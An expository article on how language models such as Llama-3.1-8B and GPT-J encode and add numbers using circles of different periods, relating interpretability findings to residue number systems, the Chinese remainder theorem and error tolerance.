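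The calculation is easiest to picture with each neuron's output as an arrow in the plane of its circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. On the circle of period 10, 18 lies at 288° and 4 at 144°, which add up to 72° after removing a full turn. The neurons' arrows differ in length and direction, but their sum points roughly at 72°, though no single arrow has to. The neurons of periods 2, 5 and 20 do the same on their own circles, where the correct positions are 0°, 144° and 36°.

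So does each neuron multiply one number's coordinate by the other's, as the angle-sum identities require? In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons do keep the two numbers largely apart in their two readings. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings. This doesn't rule out products. If one neuron squares cos x + cos y and another squares cos x − cos y, the difference is

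$$(\cos x+\cos y)^2-(\cos x-\cos y)^2=4\cos x\cos y$$

For 27 and 15 on the circle of period 10, the squares of the sum and difference of the two cosines are about 1.713 and 0.477. These squares differ by 1.236, and a quarter of that is 0.309, the product of the cosines. Mixed neurons could therefore compute the identities, but the mixed readings alone don't show that they do. The evidence for a neat division of labour comes from the questions about time, while for "27 + 15 =" the evidence is less direct.

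### Why six months after August is first 14

Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does not add them by rotation, even though rotation seems ideal for the task. Months repeat every 12 steps, so on a circle of period 12, August lies at 240° and six months are a half turn, or 180°. Adding them gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. A single rotation would therefore give the right month even when the sum crosses into a new year.

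Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token for the month in every layer they probed. At the final token, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP in layer 18 has combined the inputs. At layer 18 they found circles of period 2, 5 and 10 instead. To find the month six months after August, the model apparently treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition neurons, and later turns 14 into February.

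Patching can test this directly. A circle of period 12 puts 3 and 15 at the same point, since both mean March, so a calculation on that circle would lose the difference between them. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the layer-18 state from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. With the state from "six months after August", the model printed 14. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Across all the month questions, the model printed the predicted sum more than 60% of the time (counting cases where it printed the sum plus 100), and the copied state never made it more likely to name a month. Copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February, and transfers in this direction succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

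The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It answers every question about months correctly when the sum stays within the year, but only 55% when the sum goes past December. If it added by rotating around a circle of months, the two cases would be equally easy. When the model got a question wrong, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the conversion works.

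For weekdays, the numbers that came out were consistently 4 too high, as if the model counted Monday as 5, and the researchers say they don't understand its numbering. The circles in layer 18 clearly affect the model's answer, but they don't fully control it. The researchers tried to set the sum by hand, using probes trained only on ordinary addition. Setting the phases to those of 6, for example, should make the model answer "June" to any question about months. On average this worked across all the tasks, but only after they made the circles ten times their normal size. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January".

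The circle of months is a concrete example of the gap between what a probe can find and what the addition uses.

### Rotations or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, some of which the helix study also used. They argue that these models have no single procedure for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that are each carried out by one neuron. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such rules each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

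Llama 3 8B can do arithmetic with about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, which amounts to 3,200 important neurons for each operation across the later half of the model. Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron's activity with a list of rules, such as whether a value falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder after division. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at about 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that rule covers, and had less effect on other prompts.

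*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this research into algorithmic and heuristic accounts, but the two are largely the same for rules about remainders.

Take a neuron that is active for even numbers and silent for odd ones. Its activity is ½ + ½ cos(180° × n), which is a constant plus the Fourier feature of period 2. A neuron that is active only for multiples of 5 follows

$$\tfrac15+\tfrac25\cos\theta+\tfrac25\cos 2\theta,\qquad \theta=360^\circ\times n/5$$

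This equals 1 when n is a multiple of 5 and 0 otherwise. It contains the Fourier feature of period 5 and a second wave, twice as fast, that sharpens the response. Whether to call such a neuron a rule or a wave depends mostly on how sharp its response is.

For example, one of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has two readings in the hours task. The first is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron can be described as a heuristic for that combination of remainders, but it also multiplies a periodic function of one number by a periodic function of the other, which is the kind of term a rotation needs.

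The small number of neurons is some reason to describe the addition as rotation rather than as a set of separate rules. Separate rules, with one neuron for each pair of remainders, would need 25 neurons for period 5 and 100 for period 10. Feucht and colleagues found six neurons for period 5 and 28 for all periods together. Each neuron must therefore contribute to many sums, and the answer depends on how the arrows add up. This is more organised than a set of independent rules, even if it only approximates the angle-sum identities.

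The silencing experiment doesn't distinguish between the accounts. If the neurons that respond to even numbers carry a wave of period 2, removing them should also hurt sums with even numbers most. The model's mistakes don't distinguish between the accounts either. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers occurred because the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, not because too few rules matched. Imprecise arrows on a circle would have the same effect.

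Rules about ranges are harder to translate into waves. A neuron that is active for about 50 consecutive values resembles half a turn on the circle of period 100, but a range from 150 to 180 is narrower and would take several waves to describe. Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" for reasons of this kind, and the waves in GPT-J, which gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance, also leave something unexplained. However, Nikankin and colleagues based their list of rules on looking at the neurons, and counted a match when the overlap passed 60%. A high rate of matches shows that the rules describe the neurons reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out a more general method that the neurons carry out together.

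*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) is a philosophical paper that draws on this research. It treats the 28 neurons as a general algorithm made of parallel parts, each ambiguous alone, and describes addition in Anthropic's model Claude as a coalition of heuristics. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the answer at around 92 and another works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The two cases may be more alike than these descriptions make them sound, because a circle of period 10 stores the final digit, and a long period or a line can provide a rough size.

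### How far the findings extend

Many language models seem to store numbers in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. They also tested probes built from sine waves in six models, on numbers in ordinary text such as recipes and medical notes, and most recovered more than 90% of the numbers. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

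These results describe how models represent numbers, and models that share a representation may still add in different ways. Fu and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add single-token numbers, and the kind of representation that emerged depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. They attribute this to the several strategies that such sums allow. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, also need further steps to combine the digits.

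In the helix study, a helix for a + b fits the final token less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs let it use other methods as well. Part of the gap might have a simpler cause, since their helix has no circles of period 20 or 50, and Feucht and colleagues later found neurons for both in Llama. But the 28 neurons they found all come from Llama, and they caution against assuming that other models contain the same mechanism.

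## How do several periods together identify one number?

A circle of period 10 stores only a number's remainder after division by 10, so 42 has the same position as 2, 32 and 142. A model that adds on circles must therefore combine several of them to identify one answer. Computer engineers worked on a version of this problem in the 1950s while looking for faster ways to do arithmetic.

### Numbers as lists of remainders

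A *residue number system* writes an integer as its residues for several moduli instead of as digits. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 27 becomes (0, 2, 6) and 15 becomes (0, 0, 1). To add the two numbers, we add each pair of residues and subtract the modulus if the result reaches it:

| Number | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 0 |

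In the last column, 6 + 1 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 0. The result (0, 2, 0) is the list for 42, and each column can be added without using the others.

*The Residue Number System* (Garner, 1959) presented the system as a way for computers to add, subtract and multiply without carrying. Garner also noted that it makes division difficult, and that it is hard to tell which of two lists of residues stands for the larger number. He concluded that the system suited some control problems but probably not general-purpose computing. *Optimal Small-Bitwidth Moduli Set for Residue Number Systems* (Gorodecky, 2026) explains that modern circuits face the same trade-off. Each residue gets its own channel and all channels can run at once, but comparison and division remain hard.

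The list (0, 2, 0) is only useful if it stands for a single number. If no two moduli share a factor larger than 1 (such moduli are *coprime*), the *Chinese remainder theorem* guarantees that each list of residues belongs to exactly one integer from 0 to one less than the product of the moduli. For 3, 5 and 7 the product is 105, so the numbers from 0 to 104 all have different lists, and 105 has the same list as 0.

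If two numbers have the same remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 7, their difference is a multiple of all three, and therefore of 105. Two different numbers from 0 to 104 differ by less than 105, so they can't have the same remainders. There are 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 possible lists of remainders, as many as there are numbers in the range, so each list belongs to exactly one number.

Turning a list back into a number takes three constants, one for each modulus. Each constant must leave a remainder of 1 for its own modulus and 0 for the other two. In Gorodecky's general recipe, we divide 105 by the modulus and then multiply by whatever makes the remainder 1. For the modulus 3, this gives 35, which leaves 2 when divided by 3, and doubling it gives 70, which leaves 1. For 5 and 7, the quotients 21 and 15 already leave 1. The number is therefore

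$$n=(70\,r_3+21\,r_5+15\,r_7)\bmod 105$$

where r₃, r₅ and r₇ are the three residues. For (0, 2, 0) this gives 70 × 0 + 21 × 2 + 15 × 0 = 42. For the list of 27 it gives 0 + 42 + 90 = 132, and subtracting 105 leaves 27.

The range grows quickly as we add moduli. One of Gorodecky's sets has 11 coprime moduli, none larger than 32, and their product is about 144 trillion.

A residue number system becomes a periodic code when we place each residue on a circle. On the circles of period 3, 5 and 7, 27 lies at 0°, 144° and about 308.6°, and 15 lies at 0°, 0° and about 51.4°. Rotating each point for 27 by the corresponding angle for 15 is the same operation as adding their residues for each period, and it gives 0°, 144° and 0°, the position of 42.

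### The range is the least common multiple

The range of a periodic code is the *least common multiple* of its periods. Two numbers lie at the same point on every circle when their difference is a multiple of every period, and the least common multiple is the smallest such difference. The range equals the product of the periods only if the periods are coprime.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 have a product of 100, but their least common multiple is 10, so the numbers 2, 12 and 42 share the same position on each of the three circles. Adding period 10 to periods 2 and 5 does not extend the range, because knowing whether a number is even and what remainder it leaves after division by 5 already determines its last digit.

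The same correction applies to the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 found in Llama-3.1-8B. Their product is ten million, but their range is 100. The circle of period 100 has this range by itself, and the other five can't extend it because their periods all divide 100. (Periods 20 and 50 would also reach 100 without it, since 100 is their least common multiple.)

A circle whose period isn't a whole number can take many turns to repeat a position exactly. In the modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues, the period of about 8.1 is exactly 113/14. After 8 steps the point is near its starting position, but it first returns exactly after 113 steps, or 14 full turns. Any one of that network's five circles therefore gives all 113 numbers different positions. In both models, the additional circles must serve some purpose other than increasing how many numbers have distinct positions.

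### Decoding by adding up cosines

A network doesn't need constants such as 70, 21 and 15 to find the answer. Like the modulo-113 network, it can score every candidate on each circle, add up the scores and choose the highest. If the circles hold the sum s, the score of a candidate c is

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_T\cos\!\left(360^\circ\times\frac{s-c}{T}\right)$$

with one term for each period T. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, and another candidate can only tie with it by matching it on all of them. This happens when the two numbers differ by a multiple of the least common multiple.

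The table shows the scores of five candidates when the sum is 42, for several sets of periods:

| Periods | 42 | 43 | 52 | 62 | 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2, 5, 10, 100 | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 3.31 | 0.56 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 6 | 3.06 | 3.12 | 3.50 | −0.12 |
| 4, 25 | 2 | 0.97 | −1.81 | 1.31 | 1.97 |

With period 100 alone, 42 scores only 0.002 higher than 43, because neighbouring numbers are just 3.6° apart. Adding periods 2, 5 and 10 lowers 43's score far below 42's, mainly because 43 is odd. But 52 has the same last digit as 42, so only the period-100 circle separates them, and 52 scores just 0.19 lower. Adding periods 20 and 50 widens this gap. On the circle of period 20, 52 lies opposite 42 and scores −1. With all six periods, 42 scores 6 and no other number from 0 to 99 scores above 3.5. These figures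 give every circle the same weight, which a trained model need not do.

The short periods therefore help distinguish a number from its close neighbours. Feucht and colleagues take this explanation from Zhou and colleagues and test it in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the 28 addition neurons have period 2, one pushing the answer towards odd sums and the other towards even ones. When the researchers set just these two neurons to zero in questions about months, probability moved from the correct month to neighbouring months of the wrong parity. We would expect this from the scores, because if we remove period 2 from the full set, 43 scores 4.06 out of 5 and moves ahead of 62, which scores only 2.5.

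This method works even if the periods don't divide anything evenly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* models a network's output as this sum of cosines and proves that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough. By the paper's formula, 6 circles for a modulus of 113, or 13 for a modulus of one million, are enough for the correct answer to beat every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score with a probability of 90%. A single circle can also work, but its margins are so small that networks rarely learn this solution.

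The paper compares this method with the Chinese remainder theorem, but the comparison is somewhat loose for a prime modulus such as 113, which can't be split into smaller moduli. With such a modulus, each circle is already enough to identify the number, and the others make the answer stand out more clearly.

Hanley and colleagues put all the residues into one long vector instead of on separate circles. For each modulus, they build a vector of randomly chosen angles, using only angles that complete whole turns after that many steps. They then multiply the vectors for all the moduli together, entry by entry. To compare two of the products, they average the cosines of the angle differences, so finding the closest match in a table of known integers uses the same scoring method. They mainly decode with a *resonator network*, which repeatedly improves its guess for each residue using its current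 guesses for the others. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the network compares against 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored vectors instead of 105.

### Nested periods or coprime periods?

Each of the six periods in Llama divides the longest one. A true residue number system can cover the same 100 numbers with two periods, 4 and 25. In that system, 27 is (3, 2) and 15 is (3, 15), and their sum is (2, 17), which represents 42.

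A representation with two circles is smaller than one with six, but neither circle gives the number's rough size. The numbers 17, 42, 67 and 92 all lie at the same point on the circle of period 25, and the circle of period 4 only distinguishes between them. The wrong answers with the highest scores can also be far from the correct one. In the table, where the correct answer is 42, 66 scores 1.97 out of 2 because it matches 42 on the circle of period 4 and is only one step away on the circle of period 25. The neighbouring number 43 scores just 0.97. A small error on one circle can therefore produce an answer that is wrong by 24.

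In the nested set, the circle of period 100 locates the number approximately, and the shorter periods locate it more precisely. Losing one of the shorter circles makes the answer less distinct but leaves the range at 100, whereas losing the circle of period 4 from the coprime pair reduces the range to 25.

### Why 14 can turn into 114

Because the range is 100, 14 and 114 have identical phases on all six circles in Llama. Feucht and colleagues saw this overlap when they patched states from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. The state from "six months after August" raised the probability of both 14 and 114, sometimes making 114 more likely than 14. They call this an echo, and also found it for weekdays and hours.

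In ordinary addition the model has to tell 14 from 114, so it must use something besides these six circles, such as a line, a separate code for the hundreds digit or a longer period. Feucht and colleagues suggest that questions about months don't supply this information because their sums never reach 100. Apart from the echo, the patched sums were clear, and 14 didn't also appear as 24 or 34. Those numbers match 14 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the patch must have carried more than the last digit.

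Questions about weekdays seem to need fewer periods. The model relies mainly on periods 2, 5 and 10, which can't separate 6, 16 and 26. In the numbering that best fits the patching results, Tuesday is 6, but the model's output vector for "Tuesday" is most similar to the one for 16. Seven days fit within a range of 10, so this ambiguity doesn't have to cause errors.

Feucht and colleagues found that only ordinary addition makes much use of period 100, and they say this is because only its sums can exceed 100. This can't be the full explanation, because the circle of period 100 can't separate 14 from 114 either. Period 100 may be more useful when sums are spread across the whole range from 0 to 99.

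### A peak does not guarantee a readable residue

Combining residues helps only if later layers can extract them. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign a fixed vector to each word. The peaks appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

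Readable residues were less common. Linear probes could read no residues from the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, even though its signal at period 10 was stronger than that of the transformer trained on the same text.

Fu and colleagues add up the strength of the number vectors' variation at period T and at its harmonics, the faster waves that also repeat every T steps. If this total is zero, the average vector is the same for every residue, and a linear probe of the kind they train can't do better than guessing. Some variation at the period is therefore necessary, but they prove that the total can be arbitrarily large while linear classifiers still perform barely above chance.

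Their proof uses a code that stores each number as a single length:

$$e(n)=A\times(n\bmod T)+B\times\lfloor n/T\rfloor$$

where the last factor is n/T rounded down. Take T = 10, A = 1 and B = 20. The numbers 27, 28 and 29 then have the lengths 47, 48 and 49, but 30 has the length 60. This jump occurs every ten numbers and produces a peak at period 10. A linear classifier for the last digit can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit. But the digits 0 to 9 repeat along the line, 100 times for the numbers from 0 to 999, so any long interval contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers. The classifier can be right at most 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

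The same problem can arise in many dimensions. A probe can separate the last digits if numbers with different last digits are far apart compared with the spread among numbers that have the same last digit. In the LSTM, this spread was large in the directions that mattered, and the best ratio of distance to spread was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. When the researchers added residual connections, so that each layer added to its input instead of replacing it, the LSTM's probe scores rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, where 100 is perfect.

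Whether probes can read the residues also depends on the training text. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. The transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but the probes did no better than chance. When they instead inserted sequences of numbers from other documents, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, the score at period 10 fell from 85 to 29. The score was 45 when they kept the original text but let the model see only one number at a time. So the peaks can come from how often numbers occur, but readable residues depend on the surrounding words and numbers.

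Readable residues may also help a model learn arithmetic. The model trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. This evidence is only suggestive, because randomizing the numbers also removes everything else the text could teach about quantities.

Fu and colleagues probed eight models for residues besides those for 2, 5 and 10, and most were near chance at period 7. DeepSeek-V3 was the exception, scoring 99 at period 3, 84 at period 7 and 92 at period 9. Periods 7, 9 and 10 together have a range of 630, so this model's embeddings hold something close to a true residue number system alongside the decimal periods. We can't tell from the probes whether the model uses those residues to add.

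### Why 2, 5 and 10?

The rotation argument works for any period, so the choice of 2, 5 and 10 needs a separate explanation. To look for one, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When each number was a single token, the results were inconsistent, but with numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three, both optimisers they tried led to nearly perfect probes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

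Splitting numbers into groups of three digits makes modular addition part of the task. To work out 1,627 + 2,815 = 4,442, the model must produce 442 as its last token. It gets this from 627 + 815 = 1,442 by dropping the thousands, which is addition modulo 1,000. Each earlier token follows the same rule, with a possible carry from the group to its right. A further experiment with six-digit sums confirmed that the residues depend on the tokeniser. They appeared when it used groups of three digits, but not when most six-digit numbers had a token of their own.

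The researchers also trained models to add six-digit numbers written in different bases. The probes were perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and at periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, peaks appeared at seemingly arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the periods come from the way numbers are written, at least in models trained only on addition.

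Fu and colleagues explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split because 2 is the only prime factor of 16, so they argue that training puts too little pressure on the model to learn the smaller periods.

However, parity is as well defined in base 16 as in base 10. The last base-16 digit shows whether a number is even, and the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. The same is true for remainders after division by 4 and 8. But base 16 has no set of shorter circles that can identify the last digit by themselves. The periods 2, 4 and 8 together distinguish only 8 values, so the network would need a longer circle to identify the digit, and the shorter ones could only sharpen the result. This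 would weaken the incentive to learn the shorter circles but not remove it, since short periods also sharpen the result in Llama.

Other networks also learn circles without a coprime split, as the modulo-113 network did with its prime modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, both for primes and for powers of two such as 64 and 256. Its results for modulus 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, give Fu and colleagues some support, since networks tended to learn frequencies that divided the modulus exactly. But networks whose moduli have a coprime split often learned only one such frequency, along with others that didn't divide the modulus.

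Language models can also learn remainders for powers of two. DeepSeek-V3 scored 98 at period 4 and 95 at period 8, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 96 at period 4. If coprime splits determined the periods directly, we would expect periods of 8 and 125 for three-digit tokens, rather than 2, 5 and 10, because 1,000 = 8 × 125.

The lack of a coprime split may contribute to the result in base 16, but it isn't enough to explain it. Training models in more bases would test this better. Base 9 has no coprime split either, so if a model trained in base 9 had readable remainders modulo 3, the explanation would be wrong. Base 12 splits into 3 and 4, so if the explanation is right, remainders modulo 3 and 4 should both be readable.

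## How much noise can a periodic code withstand?

Two numbers can have different positions in a code and still be easy to confuse if those positions are close together. A trained network adds no random noise when it runs, but its number vectors still deviate from their ideal positions because other information shares the residual stream and a layer may only approximate the products that a rotation needs. To compare codes, we can treat these deviations as random noise and work out how far apart each code places its values and how often noise of a given size moves a point past the midpoint between two of them.

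### How far apart the values lie

On a circle of radius 1 and period T, two values that are k steps apart lie at a distance of

$$2\sin\!\left(180^\circ\times\frac{k}{T}\right)$$

On a circle of radius 1 and period T, the points for two numbers that differ by k are 2 sin(180° × k/T) apart. Lines from the centre to the two points meet at an angle of 360° × k/T. Halving that angle gives two right-angled triangles, each with a side of length sin(180° × k/T) opposite the halved angle, and these two sides add up to the distance between the points. Neighbours are therefore 2 sin 18° ≈ 0.62 apart on the circle of period 10, but only 2 sin 1.8° ≈ 0.063 apart on the circle of period 100.

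With several circles, the distance between two numbers is the square root of the sum of their squared distances on each circle, because each circle has its own dimensions. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the numbers 42 and 43 are at opposite points on the circle of period 2, and their total distance across all four circles is 2.40. The closest pairs in this code are n and n ± 10. They coincide on the first three circles, so only the circle of period 100 separates them, by 0.62.

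With the coprime periods 3, 5 and 7, the closest pairs are n and n ± 15. They coincide on the circles of periods 3 and 5 and are one step apart on the circle of period 7, which is a distance of 0.87.

These distances also explain the scores candidates get when a network adds up cosines. When all circles have radius 1, a candidate at distance d from the correct answer scores d²/2 less than the correct answer. For 52 against 42 in the nested code, the difference is 0.62²/2 ≈ 0.19, which is the narrow gap in the table of scores.

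### From distances to error rates

Suppose every coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the network picks the nearest valid point. It picks a wrong value at distance d over the correct one when the noise moves the point more than d/2 towards the wrong value. The probability of this error is P(Z > d/(2σ)), where Z is a standard normal variable. For the nested code with σ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.618/0.4 ≈ 1.55, so the probability is about 6%. Each number has two such neighbours, so about 12% of readings are wrong.

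The table gives the same calculation for the other codes. It also includes a line with 100 evenly spaced points.

| Code | Closest values | Distance | Wrong, σ = 0.1 | Wrong, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from −2 to 2 | n and n ± 1 | 0.04 | 83% | 91% |
| Period 100 | n and n ± 1 | 0.063 | 75% | 88% |
| Periods 2, 5, 10, 100 | n and n ± 10 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Periods 3, 5, 7 | n and n ± 15 | 0.87 | 0.001% | 3% |

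The line runs from −2 to 2 because the nested code's vectors have length 2, with each of its four circles contributing 1 to the squared length. The single circle is at a disadvantage in this table because its vectors have length 1, but doubling its radius still leaves 75% of readings wrong at σ = 0.2. Stretching the coprime code's vectors to length 2 lowers its error rate from 3% to about 1%.

A single circle is hardly better than a line at separating 100 values. The noise would have to stay below about 1.2% of the radius for the value to be read correctly 99% of the time. Several circles can tolerate much more noise. Each extra circle adds noisy coordinates, but noise causes an error only if it pushes the point towards another valid position, and the circles with short periods move most of those positions far away.

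Noise also builds up when a network adds. The phase of a sum includes the phase errors of both numbers, so adding four numbers with noise of 0.1 each gives a result with noise of about 0.2. In the nested code, this raises the error rate from 0.2% to 12%. If the network moved each number to its nearest valid point before adding, the total error rate would be less than 1%.

### The code determines the kind of error

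Noise rarely changes the last digit in the nested code. To do so, it has to move a point across a gap of at least 2.24, while an error of 10 requires crossing only 0.62. At σ = 0.2, almost every wrong reading of 42 is therefore 32 or 52. On a line, most wrong readings would be near misses such as 41 and 43.

In the coprime code, errors scatter across the range. The number 42 has the residues (0, 2, 0), and the most likely error is one step on the circle of period 7, which gives 27 or 57. A step on the circle of period 5 gives 21 or 63. A step on the circle of period 3 can change the residues to (1, 2, 0), which represent 7. At σ = 0.2, this last error occurs in only about one reading in 130,000 because the three points on that circle are far apart. The coprime code makes fewer errors than the nested code, but its errors are unrelated to the number's size or last digit.

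GPT-J's mistakes fit the nested code well. It gets about 1,950 sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these numbers are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for GPT-J's errors. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, or it might build the helix correctly and then misread it. If failed carries were the cause, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test found no significant link between the two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the first explanation as falsified. "Falsified" is a little strong for a test that found no difference, but the figures imply more than 400 errors of −10, enough to reveal a large effect.

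They then looked at the logits for all possible answers from 0 to 198. The most common dominant period was 10, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also got high logits. The logits also tended to fall as the candidates got larger. This bias toward smaller numbers explains why errors of −10 outnumber errors of +10, which the distances alone don't account for.

These results don't show where in the model the error arises. An imprecise phase on the circle of period 100 would produce errors of 10 without any failed carry, even if the later layers read the circle perfectly. We also can't tell from the errors whether GPT-J uses a circle of period 100 or a separate circle for the tens digit, because a one-step slip on either gives an error of 10. But the errors are evidence against a line or a coprime code as the main source of the exact answer. About a quarter of the wrong numbers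 are not off by 10, far more than this simple noise model predicts, so some of GPT-J's errors must have another cause.

### What if the circles have different sizes?

The calculation so far uses a radius of 1 for every circle. In GPT-J's number vectors, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the Fourier features roughly increase in size with period. Enlarging the circle of period 100 moves n and n ± 10 further apart, which protects the code where it is weakest.

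The predicted error changes only if the circles differ greatly in size. If the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 have radius 1, n ± 10 remains the closest wrong answer until the circle of period 100 has a radius of about 3.7. Beyond that, n ± 2 is closer. The sizes were measured on the numbers in the prompt, before the first layer, and the circles for the sum at the final token may have different proportions.

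The distances between GPT-J's number vectors also show that equal circles are too simple a model. After the first layer, the distance between two numbers from 0 to 99 keeps growing with their difference, though less than proportionally, and also shows a pattern of period 10. With four equal circles, 42 would be closer to 52 than to 43. The line and the larger long-period features presumably account for the steady growth, but their contributions don't simply add, because the sine of period 100 points in a similar direction to the line. A large distance between two vectors also only helps if later layers use the directions that separate them.

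### Spare periods as protection

The circles of period 20 and 50 in Llama-3.1-8B don't extend the range, but they make the code far more resistant to noise. The distance between the codes for n and n ± 10 rises from 0.62 to 2.40, mostly because of the circle of period 20. The codes closest to that of n are now those of n ± 20 and n ± 40, at a distance of 2.24. If all six circles had radius 1, fewer than one reading in ten million would be wrong at σ = 0.2.

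Removing a circle should change which errors are most likely. Without the period-2 circle, neighbours become the closest pair in the code, 1.37 apart instead of 2.43. Consistent with this, neighbouring months became more likely when Feucht and colleagues silenced Llama's two parity neurons. The two neurons write in almost the same direction but have opposite effects because the activity of one is always negative.

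In the four-circle code, by contrast, removing period 2 would still leave n and n ± 10 as the closest pairs, so we would expect errors of 10 to remain the most common. The result in Llama therefore fits a code with additional circles with periods between 10 and 100, though the experiment covered only questions about months, for which the longest periods matter little.

### Trading range for error correction

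Engineers who work with remainders have studied this kind of redundancy in detail. Guo and Xia (2026), in *Exact Dynamic Range–Robustness Tradeoff for Chinese Remainder Theorem*, distinguish between codes that tolerate a few completely wrong residues and codes that tolerate a small error in every residue. Both kinds of code represent a smaller range of numbers in order to tolerate these errors.

To tolerate a completely wrong residue, we can add moduli that the range doesn't require. Suppose we only need the numbers from 0 to 104 but store residues for 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Two different numbers in this range share at most two of the five residues, because sharing three would make their difference at least 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The number 42 becomes (0, 2, 0, 9, 3). If the first residue changes to 1, the list still matches 42 in four places. Any other number in the range matches it in at most three,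 which are two of the unchanged residues and the wrong one. Choosing the best match therefore always corrects a single wrong residue. In exchange, we use only 105 of the 15,015 numbers that the five moduli could represent.

The *robust Chinese remainder theorem* handles small errors in every residue. The first step is to recover how many whole turns the number has made on each circle. Once we know these counts, small errors in the residues cause only small errors in the result.

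*Moduli Selection in Robust Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Yan, Gan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the moduli 18 and 25.5, which together have a range of 306. The value 40 makes two full turns on the first circle and one on the second, leaving remainders of 4 and 14.5, with a difference of −10.5. Over the full range, the possible differences are multiples of 1.5, so the true difference can be recovered if errors shift the measured one by less than 0.75.

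Restricting the range lets the code tolerate much larger errors. For values below 54, only five differences are possible: −18, −10.5, 0, 7.5 and 15. They are at least 7.5 apart, so we can still identify the correct one if errors shift the difference by less than 3.75. Suppose we measure remainders of 6 and 13 instead of 4 and 14.5. Their difference is −7, which is closest to −10.5, so we still recover two turns of the first circle and one of the second. The first circle gives 36 + 6 = 42, the second gives 25.5 + 13 = 38.5, and their average is 40.25. Yan and colleagues also give an intermediate setting, where a range of 127.5 leaves the differences at least 3 apart.

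Tolerating errors in the remainders can greatly reduce the range. With the moduli 7, 11, 17 and 19, exact remainders identify 24,871 numbers. Guo and Xia calculate that the range falls to 136 numbers if the first remainder may be off by 2 and each of the others by 1, and the method then only guarantees a result within 1 of the true number. This may be enough for measuring a distance, but a language model that must answer 42 cannot answer 41, so it would still need an exact last digit to correct the estimate.

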